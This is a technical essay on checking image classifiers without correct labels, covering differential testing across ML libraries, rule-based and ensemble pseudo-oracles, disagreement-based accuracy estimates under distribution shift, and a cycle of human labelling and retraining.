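Two implementations of the same learning algorithm can give different answers even if neither has a bug. In *Differential testing for machine learning*, Herbold and Tunkel (2022) tested how often this happens by comparing Scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret, four established libraries written for different programming languages. Differential testing runs several implementations on the same data and looks for differences, as Alebiosu and colleagues did with their nearest-neighbour programs.

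Herbold and Tunkel first had to find settings that should make two implementations behave identically. No algorithm had the same default settings in all its implementations. In one version of logistic regression, for example, Scikit-learn takes the inverse of the number the other libraries use to control how strongly the model avoids extreme weights. A tester who entered the same number in every library would be comparing different models. For decision trees, they found no matching settings.

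Herbold and Tunkel ended up with 87 pairs of implementations. They trained each pair on four small two-class datasets and compared the pair's answers on both the training data and separate test data, making 696 comparisons.

| What differed | Comparisons | Any difference | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 696 | 457 (65.6%) | 67 (9.6%) |
| Scores | 432 | 313 (72.4%) | 141 (32.6%) |

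There are fewer comparisons of scores than of labels because some implementations don't provide scores. At the significance threshold used, about 35 label comparisons would be significant by chance, roughly half of the 67 that were.

Some differences were trivial, such as when one program gave an example a score of 0.499 and another gave it 0.501, which put the example in different classes. Others were harder to explain. A linear support vector machine has a precise mathematical definition and, except in rare cases, should have the same best solution in every implementation, but no two implementations gave exactly the same results. Herbold and Tunkel suggest that the causes include vague descriptions of algorithms, undocumented fixed settings, and changes that make a program faster or numerically more stable. They could not tell which differences were bugs, because finding the causes would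 have required a detailed review of all four libraries.

This is consistent with Alebiosu and colleagues finding nine faults by comparing up to twenty programs at once. Two programs that disagree can't form a majority, and in the four libraries, often no implementation was a clear outlier even when more than two were available.

Flagging only significant differences in labels would reduce alarms from 457 to 67, but it would miss bugs that affect only a few inputs. The test also needs a whole batch of answers, so a company could use it to find out whether a new version of its digit reader behaves differently from the old one, but not which form the new version has misread.

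### The cost of a more sensitive check

A check can usually detect more failures if it accepts weaker evidence. Guerriero and colleagues tested this with ICOS. Some of its learned rules come from a decision tree trained on the same pictures as the network. Such a rule might label a picture as a 1 if it has bright pixels in certain places and dark ones in others. If the rule applies and the network gives another label, ICOS raises an alarm.

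A rule's support is the number of training pictures it covers, and its confidence is the share of those pictures it classifies correctly. ICOS normally keeps only rules with a confidence of at least 0.99 and a high support, which for MNIST means at least 140 pictures. Guerriero and colleagues then dropped the support requirement and finally used every rule.

With every rule, the detection rate rose by about 26% on average across the four datasets. These increases are relative, since the 42% reported for CIFAR10 would push its original rate of about 66% above 100% if it meant percentage points. The false-alarm rate roughly doubled on ImageNet, roughly tripled on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and rose to almost fifteen times its original level on MNIST.

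The counts below are estimates for 10,000 pictures, based on the average rates of the three networks for each dataset and the reported increases.

| Rules | Detected, MNIST | False alarms, MNIST | Detected, CIFAR10 | False alarms, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence and high support | 305 | 76 | 2,182 | 1,660 |
| High confidence, any support | 333 | 378 | 2,422 | 2,540 |
| All rules | 366 | 1,133 | 3,098 | 5,196 |

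On MNIST, using all the rules instead of the strictest selection detects 61 more failures but adds about 1,060 false alarms, or 17 for each additional failure. On CIFAR10, it adds only about four false alarms per additional failure, but this is hardly better than checking at random. The strictest selection leaves so many CIFAR10 failures undetected that random checks of the remaining pictures would find one failure for every 4.4 right answers. On MNIST, random checks would find one failure for about every 106 right answers, so the extra rules are still useful despite their many false alarms.

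### How many alarms to review

A reviewer who opens every alarm has to look at 1 / precision alarms, on average, to find one real failure. The next table shows this number for the rates measured on network B, assuming that those rates don't change with the deployed model's accuracy. The second column shows how many randomly picked answers the reviewer would have to read, on average, to find one failure.

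| Accuracy of the deployed model | Random answers | Majority oracle's alarms | SelfChecker's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 96.8% | 31 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 99.5% | 200 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 18 | 115 |

When a classifier is 99.5% accurate, a reviewer has to read 200 answers on average to find one failure. Even a precision of 22% reduces that to between four and five flagged answers. Whether reviewing them is worthwhile depends on how much a review costs compared with an undetected failure. If the failure costs 50 times as much, an alarm is worth reviewing as long as it has more than a 2% chance of being right.

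The majority oracle needs fewer reviews per failure found, but it also finds fewer failures. On network B, SelfChecker would raise about 1,000 more alarms per 10,000 digits and catch 137 more misread digits, or about seven additional reviews for each additional failure. The extra reviews might be worthwhile for a company that loses an hour of work over every misread form.

False alarms can also cause unnecessary work when nobody reviews them individually. In Guerriero and colleagues' iterative assessment method, people label 500 inputs if the predicted accuracy drops more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release. With SelfChecker's rates on network B, the predicted accuracy would be about 88%, almost nine points below the true 96.8%. People would then have to label new inputs in every round, even if nothing had changed. An operator could avoid this by instead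 comparing the predicted accuracy with the share of answers that the same check passed before release.

The distribution of a model's probabilities can help a reviewer decide what to look for. Liem and Panichella measured it with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to label *i*. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and about 3.3 when ten labels are equally likely. When all four of their models missed the official label and had high entropy, the picture sometimes contained no clear object. In one case, cropping had removed a kneepad and left only a white patch. When the models had low entropy and agreed with one another, as with the baseball, the official label was the more likely problem. Reviewers could sort a majority oracle's alarms in the same way.

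#### When to raise the vote threshold

With more than two comparison models, a team can reduce the number of alarms by requiring a larger majority to raise one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what fraction of the alarms it removes are false.

In the earlier example, 9,000 of the 10,000 digits are easy and 1,000 are hard. Five comparison models each misread 5% of the easy digits and 55% of the hard ones, and all the models that misread a digit give it the same wrong label. The deployed model does not vote. The table counts alarms by how many comparison models agree on a different label from the deployed model's. It first covers a deployed model that is as good as the others, then a better one that misreads 0.5% of the easy digits and 20% of the hard ones.

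| Models against the deployed model | Equally good: justified | Equally good: false | Better: justified | Better: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 161 | 161 | 56 | 280 |
| Four | 154 | 93 | 32 | 165 |
| Five | 358 | 23 | 39 | 40 |

If the deployed model is as good as the five comparison models, a three-to-two vote against it leaves three equally good models on each side, so the alarm is as likely to be false as justified. Requiring four votes raises the precision of the remaining alarms from 71% to 82%, but discards alarms for 161 real failures. That is worthwhile only if missing a failure is less harmful than doing two reviews. Requiring all five votes raises precision to 94%, but 62% of the alarms it removes are justified.

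If the deployed model is better than the comparison models, only one in six alarms with three or four votes identifies a real failure. Requiring all five votes would remove these 533 alarms but miss 88 real failures, which is worthwhile if missing a failure is less bad than doing about six reviews. A higher threshold can also make sense when an alarm triggers an automatic response, such as braking a car, because a false alarm may then do much more harm than wasting a few seconds of a reviewer's time.

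## What happens when the training data do not match the inputs in use

The comparison models in a majority oracle usually learn from the same examples as the deployed model. Guerriero and colleagues write that the performance of such oracles "degrades significantly" when those examples don't represent the inputs in use. Guerriero makes the same claim in his thesis, but neither work measures the effect for a majority oracle. In the thesis, he tests three other checks after switching pairs of labels in the training data. He leaves out the majority oracle, arguing in a footnote that by design it could not detect the resulting mistakes, because all three networks would learn from the same switched labels.

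The argument is convincing for a label switch, but the claim covers unrepresentative training data in general. On unfamiliar inputs, the networks may all make the same mistake, which then wins the vote, or they may each make a different one, which splits it.

Whether the vote catches errors caused by wrong labels also depends on when the labels became wrong. Guerriero switched labels in the training data and left the operational pictures unchanged. Two accurate comparison models trained on separately labelled pictures would usually have outvoted the deployed model when it classified a 2 as a 7. But if the correct labels change after release, separate training sets don't help, because all of them predate the change.

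### Changed labels, unchanged inputs

Unless a trained model is retrained, its answer depends only on the input. If the same kinds of pictures keep arriving in the same proportions, the models give the same answers in the same proportions, even when the correct labels have changed. In this case P(*y* | *x*) changes and P(*x*) does not. The votes, the confidence scores and the outputs of the inner layers all have the same distribution as before, so no check that uses only these can detect the change, however many models there are or however diverse they are. For example, SelfChecker's estimate barely moved after the switch of 2 and 7 described earlier.

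The three models from the earlier voting example are each 90% accurate on ten equally common digits, and their errors are independent. If full disagreement counts as a pass, a majority oracle passes 91.8% of the deployed model's answers. Now suppose that 2s and 7s exchange labels. Answers for these two digits become wrong, except the few where the model had confused a 2 with a 7, and the actual accuracy falls to 72.2%. The predicted accuracy stays at 91.8%. Among 10,000 answers, mistakes rise from 1,000 to 2,778 but alarms stay at 821, so the detection rate falls from 81% to 29%.

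### Changed inputs

When the pictures themselves change, the models' answers can change too, so the vote may reflect the change. This depends on how the models' new mistakes overlap.

Suppose a new scanner loses the horizontal bar of many 7s, and all three models classify the remaining vertical stroke as a 1. If 20% of the inputs now lead all three models to the same wrong label, and nothing changes for the other 80%, the classifier's actual accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.72. The oracle passes all the affected answers, so the accuracy it predicts is 0.8 × 0.918 + 0.2, or about 0.93, slightly higher than the 0.918 it predicted before the shift.

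Suppose instead that the scanner adds random specks and smears, which lower each model's accuracy to 60% but leave the errors independent. The wrong labels vary, so the three models often give three different answers. The predicted accuracy depends mostly on the rule for full disagreement: it is 0.84 if full disagreement passes and 0.54 if it raises an alarm.

The table compares these cases with the label swap and with the original situation.

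| | No shift | Two labels swapped | Shared mistake on 20% of inputs | Scattered mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 90.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| Predicted accuracy if full disagreement passes | 91.8% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 83.9% |
| Predicted accuracy if full disagreement raises an alarm | 89.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 53.9% |
| Inputs with full disagreement | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
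| Detection rate if full disagreement passes | 81% | 29% | 23% | 38% |

The detection rate falls in all three cases, which supports the claim by Guerriero and colleagues. But an operator would notice only the scattered mistakes, and the shared mistake would never trigger new labelling under the five-point rule described earlier. The scattered mistakes would trigger it, because they lower the predicted accuracy by about 8 points if full disagreement counts as a pass and by 35 if it doesn't.

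The share of inputs with full disagreement is a more sensitive signal for scattered mistakes, since it rises twelvefold. Recording it takes no extra work, even if the oracle passes those answers. If full disagreement triggers an alarm, the oracle detects 91% of scattered mistakes but raises 960 false alarms in 10,000 answers.

Real shifts probably cause both kinds of mistake, which makes the predicted accuracy hard to interpret. If all three models fell to 72% accuracy with independent errors, an oracle that counts a three-way disagreement as a pass would predict 85%. With the shared mistake, it predicts 93% for the same actual accuracy.

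### New class frequencies and unknown classes

A change in how common the classes are can also make the vote's accuracy estimate less reliable, even if every class looks the same as before. Suppose each of the three models reads 8s with 70% accuracy and every other digit with 92.2%, which gives 90% overall when all digits are equally common. If 8s then grow from a tenth of the inputs to half, the actual accuracy falls from 90% to 81.1%, but the predicted accuracy falls only from 92.4% to 88.8%. The detection rate drops from 75% to 57%, because the two comparison models are less likely to both be right about an 8 than about another digit.

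Correcting the estimate with the old detection and false-alarm rates would give 85.2%, which doesn't solve the problem. But the rates for each digit have not changed, so an operator who knows the new frequencies can use them to weight each digit's accuracy and calculate the overall accuracy. The shift is also easy to spot because the share of 8s among the deployed model's answers rises from about 8% to 35%.

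An unknown class is one that isn't on the classifier's list. If people start writing letters in a field meant for digits, every answer to a letter is wrong, and the vote can only flag the answer if the models disagree. If all three models read the letter O as 0, the mistake passes. If the models instead choose among the ten digits at random, the check detects 9% of the mistakes when full disagreement passes, as for the random guessers earlier, but 81% when full disagreement raises an alarm, because all three answers differ on 72% of the letters. For unfamiliar inputs, the rule for full disagreement can therefore affect detection more than the majority vote does.

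### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An operator who only wants to know the overall accuracy can use a simpler statistic, the disagreement rate, which is the share of inputs that two models label differently. Measuring it needs no correct labels. If each model is wrong on a share *ε* of the inputs, the disagreement rate can range from 0, when their mistakes are identical, to 2*ε*, when they never misclassify the same input.

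Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained on separate data disagree at a rate close to their error rate, *ε*. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same when both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random seed. They varied the width, depth and other settings of networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), trained two copies of each network, and compared the copies on test pictures. The error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate with separate training data. It was 1 to 1.3 times with the same data, so a disagreement rate of 10% would then suggest an error of 10% to 13%.

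Even networks that misclassified at least half of the pictures roughly followed this pattern. The disagreement rate also ranked the settings well, with correlation measures generally above 0.85. These high values came partly from the large difference between networks trained with and without artificially altered copies of the pictures. Within either group, the measures were around 0.6 to 0.7.

#### Why good estimates can come from a poor detector

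These results seem to conflict with the low detection rates of the majority oracle, but both can have the same cause. Take one comparison model and raise an alarm whenever it disagrees with the deployed model. Suppose both models have an error rate of *ε*. Let *s* be the share of inputs where they give the same wrong label and *w* the share where they give different wrong labels. Then

disagreement = 2*ε* − 2*s* − *w*.

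For this to equal *ε*, *s* must be (*ε* − *w*) / 2. The missed failures are the inputs counted in *s*. The false alarms are the inputs where only the comparison model is wrong. These amount to *ε* − *s* − *w*, which also equals (*ε* − *w*) / 2, so the missed failures and false alarms cancel exactly.

If both models have an error rate of 10% and never give different wrong labels for the same input, 10,000 answers would contain 500 detected failures, 500 missed failures and 500 false alarms. The accuracy estimate would be exactly right, but the check would find only half of the mistakes, and half of its alarms would be false. A majority oracle built from such models would do no better at finding mistakes, because a comparison model is right on at most half of the inputs that the deployed model gets wrong. The oracle would detect other mistakes only when both comparison models agree on a different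 wrong label.

#### Calibration

Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality by calibration. Imagine training the same network many times, and let *hₖ*(*x*) be the share of these training runs that give input *x* the label *k*. The runs are calibrated if, among all the cases where 80% of them give a certain label, that label is right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. For a single input,

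disagreement = 1 − Σ *hₖ*(*x*)²

error = 1 − Σ *hₖ*(*x*) P(*k* | *x*),

where both sums run over the labels. Suppose that for a group of similar scrawls, 80% of the runs answer 7 and 20% answer 1. Two runs then disagree with probability 1 − (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.32. If 80% of the scrawls are really 7s and the rest are 1s, a run is also wrong with probability 0.32. If only 60% are 7s, the runs are too confident. The error rises to 0.44, but the disagreement remains 0.32.

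Jiang and colleagues prove that if the runs are calibrated, their average disagreement equals their average error. More generally, the gap between the two averages is at most a measure of how far the runs are from being calibrated. The theorem applies to any set of inputs, including shifted ones, as long as the runs are calibrated on those inputs.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the method circular. People use disagreement because they have no labels for the new inputs, but checking calibration on those inputs requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a preprint of the note. Kirsch and Gal also show that the result has little to do with separate training runs, since the same algebra holds for a single model that gives each label a probability. In effect, the estimate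 is the accuracy the model would have if its own probabilities were correct.

In one example with two classes, A and B, A is right 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of only 20%. If the model picks its answers at random according to its probabilities, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 38%. If those probabilities were correct, its accuracy would be 0.2² + 0.8², or 68%. Two training runs that each picked answers this way would disagree on 32% of the inputs, while each would be wrong on 62%.

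Kirsch and Gal found it unsafe to keep using the method on the assumption that runs calibrated before release remain calibrated. Calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, even on ordinary test data. It also got worse when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on pictures from CINIC-10, another image dataset. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable on the inputs where an operator most needs it.

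#### Which shifts disagreement has tracked

Jiang and colleagues tested shifted inputs with PACS, a collection that shows the same seven classes as photos, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on the others, which gives twelve combinations. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was approximately equal to the error in nine of the twelve. The exceptions were photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos. Photos and sketches probably differ more than any other two styles, so the estimate may fail when the shift is large. But the estimate held from cartoons to photos, although it failed from photos to cartoons. Jiang and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

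*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids assuming that disagreement equals error. It uses a whole collection of networks instead of one pair and looks at how agreement changes between the old inputs and the new ones:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the old inputs and on the new ones.
2. Plot one against the other and check that the points lie near a straight line.
3. Measure each network's accuracy on the old inputs, where labels exist.
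4. Use the line to convert that accuracy into an estimate for the new inputs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that pairs of networks that agree on 95% of the old inputs agree on 85% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of the old inputs agree on 75% of the new ones. The line through these points is new = 2 × old − 105. Using the same line for accuracy, a network that is 92% accurate on the old inputs would have an estimated accuracy of 79% on the new ones.

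The method relies on the empirical finding that when the agreement points lay on a line, the networks' accuracies usually lay on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. The pattern held across a wide range of datasets and neural networks, and the resulting estimates were better than those of earlier methods. It seems to be specific to neural networks, and the paper does not claim it is universal.

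The straight line in step 2 is a useful check because it needs no labels for the new inputs, but it can't confirm that accuracy follows the same line. In the scanner example, where 20% of the inputs lead every model to the same wrong label, each pair's new agreement is 0.8 times its old agreement plus 0.2. The points lie exactly on a line, but each model's new accuracy is only 0.8 times its old accuracy. For a model that was 90% accurate on the old inputs, the method would estimate 92% accuracy on the new ones, when the actual figure is 72%. After a pure label swap, agreement doesn't change, so the method would predict no loss of accuracy.

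According to Jiang and colleagues, *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021), from the same period, reported similar findings about agreement but focused more on algorithms. In self-training, models learn from provisional labels that models produced. This could adapt an ensemble to new inputs, but it would tend to reinforce any mistake in those labels that all the models share.

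#### Searching for a model that disagrees

Shared mistakes are invisible to models that happen to agree. A newer approach therefore trains a model, called the critic, to disagree. The critic learns to give the same answers as the deployed model on the old inputs and different answers on as many of the new ones as possible. The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement rate on the new inputs minus its rate on the old ones. Rosenfeld and Garg used it in 2023 to put an upper limit on the error:

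error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + largest discrepancy.

The limit holds because the correct labels are one possible set of answers for the critic. In the scanner example, they differ from the deployed model's answers on 10% of the old inputs and 28% of the new ones, so the largest discrepancy is at least 18 points. A critic that could identify the changed fifth of the inputs could disagree with the deployed model on all of those and no others, for a discrepancy of 20 points. Adding the 10% error on old inputs would give a limit of 30%, just above the actual error of 28%, whereas a majority vote would have indicated an improvement.

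The limit would be 30% even if the deployed model classified the changed inputs correctly, so it gives the highest possible error rate rather than the actual one. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mishra and Liu proposed a less conservative version in 2025. All of this assumes that each input keeps its correct label. If two labels are swapped, the inputs don't change, so no critic can find a discrepancy and the limit stays at 10%.

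The critic also has to come close to the largest discrepancy, which is difficult because neural networks learn by small adjustments, while a count of disagreements changes only in jumps. Researchers therefore replace the count with a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues prove that the substitutes used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues are flawed. Even a critic that optimizes one of them perfectly may not have the largest discrepancy, so the limit on the error could be too low.

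They propose a substitute without this flaw. It found a larger discrepancy than existing substitutes in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested, which covered several collections of shifted images. It also made Ginsberg and colleagues' statistical test for harmful shifts more sensitive. That test uses an ensemble that matches the correct labels on old data while disagreeing with the deployed model as much as possible on new data.

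Pagliardini and colleagues use a similar objective to train ensembles whose members agree on the training data and disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Comparison models trained this way might expose mistakes that ordinary models share, but they could also raise many more false alarms.

### Ensembles trained on faulty data

Chan, Narayanan and colleagues are more optimistic about voting under shift. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, they argue that an ensemble is valuable when the data in use differ from the training data. They say such differences can be treated as faults in the training data, and they tested how well a vote of seven networks tolerates these faults.

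They damaged the training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German road signs by mislabeling, repeating or removing randomly chosen examples. They then trained all seven networks, which had different designs, on the same damaged data. The table shows accuracy on undamaged test pictures, first for the majority vote and then for the most accurate single network.

| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
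|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.79% / 99.00% | 90.28% / 92.77% | 92.40% / 94.74% |
| 30% repeated | 98.75% / 98.96% | 86.93% / 84.57% | 92.02% / 93.21% |
| 30% removed | 98.68% / 97.05% | 82.02% / 79.35% | 88.26% / 86.43% |
| 30% mislabelled | 97.62% / 95.29% | 79.93% / 72.69% | 91.61% / 89.02% |

The vote was less accurate than the best single network on all three datasets when the data were undamaged, but more accurate on all three when 30% of the labels were wrong. The vote still lost accuracy with the wrong labels, including ten points on CIFAR-10, where the best single network lost twenty.

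The table gives a minimum for how many of a deployed model's mistakes the vote would catch, although Chan and colleagues didn't use the vote for that purpose. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, the vote's accuracy was 7.2 percentage points higher than the best network's. The vote must therefore have correctly overruled that network on at least 7.2% of all pictures, which is 27% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives at least 24% for the road signs and 49% for MNIST. The actual detection rates could be much higher, because the vote also overruled some correct answers, which reduced its lead in accuracy.

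Chan and colleagues' main measure makes the vote look better than the accuracies do. For a single network, it is the share of pictures that the network classified correctly after training on clean data but not after training on damaged data. For the vote, they counted only pictures that all seven networks trained on clean data had classified correctly. These are mostly easy pictures, so the comparison favours the vote. By this measure, the vote did about as well as the best single network, or better, except when 80% of the labels were wrong.

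#### Random and systematic faults

The vote still worked well partly because the wrong labels were random. When 30% of the road signs get a random wrong label, the errors spread over 42 other classes, and each wrong label appears on less than 1% of the pictures of a given sign, so the networks are unlikely to learn the same mistake. In one example, four of seven networks recognized a 70 km/h sign after training with 30% wrong labels. With 50% wrong labels, only three did, but the other four each gave a different wrong answer, so no wrong label had a majority.

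A systematic labelling error, as in the earlier example of 9s labelled 1, has the opposite effect. Removing random examples doesn't imitate most operational shifts well either. It shrinks the training set but keeps every kind of picture in about the same proportion, whereas a new scanner produces pictures that the training set never contained. The experiments therefore support voting against scattered mistakes, but do not resolve Guerriero's concern about shared ones.

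Even random removal led to some shared mistakes. After Chan and colleagues removed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, cats were affected most, and the vote often mistook them for dogs or frogs. The same combination of networks tended to be wrong about cats more often than about other classes. In deployment, the vote could therefore keep most of its overall detection rate while missing many of the model's mistakes on one class.

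#### Spread-out votes as a warning

Chan and colleagues also measured how widely the seven votes spread over the labels. They used the Shannon equitability index,

*H* = −(Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*) / ln *S*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of votes for label *i* and *S* is the number of labels. It is 0 when all the networks agree. With ten labels, it is about 0.18 when one of seven networks dissents and about 0.42 when the votes split four to two to one.

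On CIFAR-10 with undamaged training data, the average index was 0.12 when the majority vote was right and 0.41 when it was wrong. With half of the training labels wrong, the averages were 0.32 and 0.55. Spread-out votes were still a sign of a mistake, but the gap between the averages shrank from 0.29 to 0.23. The gap for the road signs shrank similarly, from 0.29 to 0.22. Part of the gap is expected because inputs without a majority have widely spread votes and can't count as right.

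The average index can be computed without correct labels, so it could serve as another estimate of lost accuracy. Across the different kinds and amounts of damage, it explained 83% of the variation in the vote's losses on CIFAR-10 and 78% on the road signs. On MNIST, where the losses were small, it explained only 11%.

*Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience*, a later paper by Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, shows how a vote of three can fail even when the wrong labels are random. They trained three networks on road signs with 30% of the labels wrong. For one picture of a slippery-road sign, two networks answered "dangerous curve left" and outvoted the third, which was right. A majority oracle would raise a false alarm here if the third network were the one deployed, and would miss the failure if either of the other two were.

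All three networks gave their answers a probability below 0.5, so low confidence could have flagged this case. The two mistaken networks also relied on similar parts of the picture. Chan and colleagues compared maps of the pixels that influenced each network and found a similarity score of 0.72 for the mistaken pair, compared with 0.53 and 0.36 for the other two pairs. They propose giving less weight to networks that rely on the same features when confidence is low. In a first test on 30 low-confidence mistakes, at least one of two networks was usually right, but neither map similarity nor confidence clearly separated these cases from those where both were wrong.

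## Adding outside knowledge and human labels

If every model has learned the same mistake from the same training data, adding more models trained on those data won't expose it. The missing information has to come from knowledge of the setting where the classifier is used or from people who label some of its inputs. ICOS, the rule-based check in the 2023 comparison, combines rules learned from data with rules based on knowledge of the setting.

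### Three kinds of rule

ICOS tests each answer against three kinds of rule, in this order, and raises an alarm at the first violation:

- Domain rules state which labels are possible for inputs from a particular source. People write them by hand.
- Training-data rules link a pattern of pixels to a label, using the decision tree described earlier.
- Network rules use the probabilities that the network gives to the labels. A random forest, which is a vote of many decision trees, learns from validation pictures how these probabilities look when an answer is right.

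Guerriero and colleagues give an example in which people enter handwritten digits through three forms. The first form accepts only digits without straight lines (0, 3, 6, 8 and 9), the second only digits made of straight lines (1, 4 and 7), and the third only digits with both curves and straight lines (2 and 5). If the digit reader answers 4 for a picture from the first form, it must be wrong, however confident it is. A domain rule can also check what a system does with an answer. For example, a car that accelerates when it is already at the speed limit has made some mistake.

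Domain rules raise no false alarms as long as they are true. For example, if someone writes a 7 on the form for curved digits and the reader correctly answers 7, the rule raises a false alarm because its assumption about the form was wrong.

On MNIST, ICOS depended mainly on the forms to catch mistakes. It caught 76% to 78% of the networks' mistakes, but only 13% when it used the training-data rules and network rules without the domain rules. If a misread digit were equally likely to come out as any of the nine other digits, the three forms alone would expose 69% of the mistakes. A coarser version with two forms, one for 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, would expose 56% by the same calculation, and ICOS caught 63% to 66% with it.

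MNIST pictures don't come from forms, so the experimenters must have used each picture's true label to decide which form it belonged to. ICOS therefore received part of the right answer, which the majority oracle and SelfChecker did not. A real company could have the same advantage only if its forms are that restrictive.

### Which label switches a domain rule catches

Guerriero and colleagues tested ICOS and SelfChecker on network C after switching the labels of two digits in its training data, using three different pairs of digits. For example, a network trained with 6 and 8 switched classifies a 6 as an 8. The rules learned from the training data contain the same switch, so only a domain rule can flag the error, and only if the two digits belong to different forms.

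| Switched labels | Three forms: {0, 3, 6, 8, 9}, {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5} | Two forms: {0–4}, {5–9} |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 7 | Different forms | Different forms |
| 5 and 6 | Different forms | Same form |
| 6 and 8 | Same form | Same form |

The results followed this pattern. With 2 and 7 switched, both versions of ICOS estimated accuracy better than SelfChecker. With 5 and 6 switched, the version with two forms did much worse. With 6 and 8 switched, SelfChecker and both versions of ICOS gave similarly bad estimates, because any form that allows a 6 also allows an 8.

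The three forms separate 31 of the 45 possible pairs of digits and the two coarser forms separate 25, so neither set of rules protects against every switch. In the earlier example, the reader mistakes 1s written with a long upstroke for 7s. The three forms would miss this error because 1 and 7 share a form, but the two coarser forms would catch it.

Guerriero and colleagues suggest adding the majority oracle to ICOS in future work. This table shows the calculated effect of adding the three forms to a vote in the earlier example, where three independent models are each 90% accurate on ten equally common digits. Full disagreement counts as a pass, and an answer also triggers an alarm if its form doesn't allow it.

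| | No switch | 2 and 7 switched | 6 and 8 switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 90.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Predicted accuracy, vote alone | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Predicted accuracy, vote and forms | 90.5% | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Detection rate, vote alone | 81% | 29% | 29% |
| Detection rate, vote and forms | 94% | 98% | 33% |

The forms improve the vote even without a switch, since many ordinary mistakes also give a digit that the form doesn't allow. With the forms, the estimate is almost exactly right after the switch of 2 and 7, but they don't change the estimate after the switch of 6 and 8.

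### A cycle of checking, labelling and retraining

In their work on iterative assessment, Guerriero and colleagues use a pseudo-oracle to decide when people should label inputs. They call the procedure DAIC, for DNN Assessment and Improvement Cycle, where DNN stands for deep neural network. Each cycle has up to eight steps:

1. Update the training and verification data with any newly labelled inputs.
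2. Train or retrain the network.
3. Measure its accuracy on the verification data, which it has not trained on.
4. Release the network.
5. Collect its inputs and answers in use.
6. Predict its accuracy in use with the pseudo-oracle.
7. Compare this prediction with the verification accuracy.
8. If the prediction is too low, have people label a sample, estimate the accuracy from their labels, and use those labels in the next cycle.

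The experiment started with 1,000 MNIST digits for training and 500 for verification, and each cycle brought 1,000 unlabelled digits. People would start labelling if the predicted accuracy fell below 0.80 or more than five percentage points below the verification accuracy. The initial verification accuracy was 0.861, so the limit started at 0.811. The switch of 2 and 7 described earlier began in cycle 4.

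The team ran eight cycles with SelfChecker as the pseudo-oracle and eight with DNN-OS, which is closely related to ICOS and uses the three forms. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Cycle | Actual accuracy, SelfChecker run | SelfChecker's prediction | Actual accuracy, DNN-OS run | DNN-OS's prediction | Estimate from human labels, DNN-OS run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.859 | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.833 | – |
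| 2 | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.863 | 0.828 | – |
| 3 | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.860 | 0.825 | – |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.868 | 0.700 | 0.678 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 0.698 | 0.861 | 0.726 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0.781 | 0.725 | 0.784 |
| 7 | 0.695 | 0.864 | 0.888 | 0.850 | – |
| 8 | 0.692 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.851 | – |

In the SelfChecker run, the predicted accuracy never fell below 0.861, so no labelling took place and the network stayed at about 70% accuracy for the last five cycles. In cycle 4, the network misclassified 30% of the digits and the predicted accuracy was 16.8 percentage points too high, so SelfChecker must have missed at least 56% of the mistakes.

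With DNN-OS, the prediction dropped to 0.678 in cycle 4, and labelling began. People labelled 500 digits in each of cycles 4, 5 and 6. The network recovered slowly at first, probably because its training data mixed old and new labels for 2s and 7s. In cycle 7, the team trained it only on the 1,500 newly labelled digits, and accuracy jumped from 0.781 to 0.888. Much of the recovery therefore seems to have come from discarding outdated labels. The labelling also took a lot of human work, since it covered half of the digits that arrived in cycles 4 to 6.

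The rules worked for this switch because 2 and 7 belong to different forms. If the team had switched 6 and 8 instead, the pictures would have come from a form that allows both answers, so DNN-OS's prediction would probably have stayed near 0.83 and labelling would not have started. The paper's claim that DAIC is robust to label shift applies only to switches between forms.

False alarms can also trigger labelling. In cycle 3, DNN-OS's prediction was only 1.4 points above the limit, although nothing had changed. An earlier version of the experiment in Guerriero's thesis used ICOS and came even closer in cycle 2, with a prediction of 0.809 and a limit of 0.808. In cycle 7, ICOS predicted an accuracy of 0.741 when it was actually 0.838, so people labelled 500 digits to investigate a drop that had not happened. Those labels were still useful because they went into the next training set.

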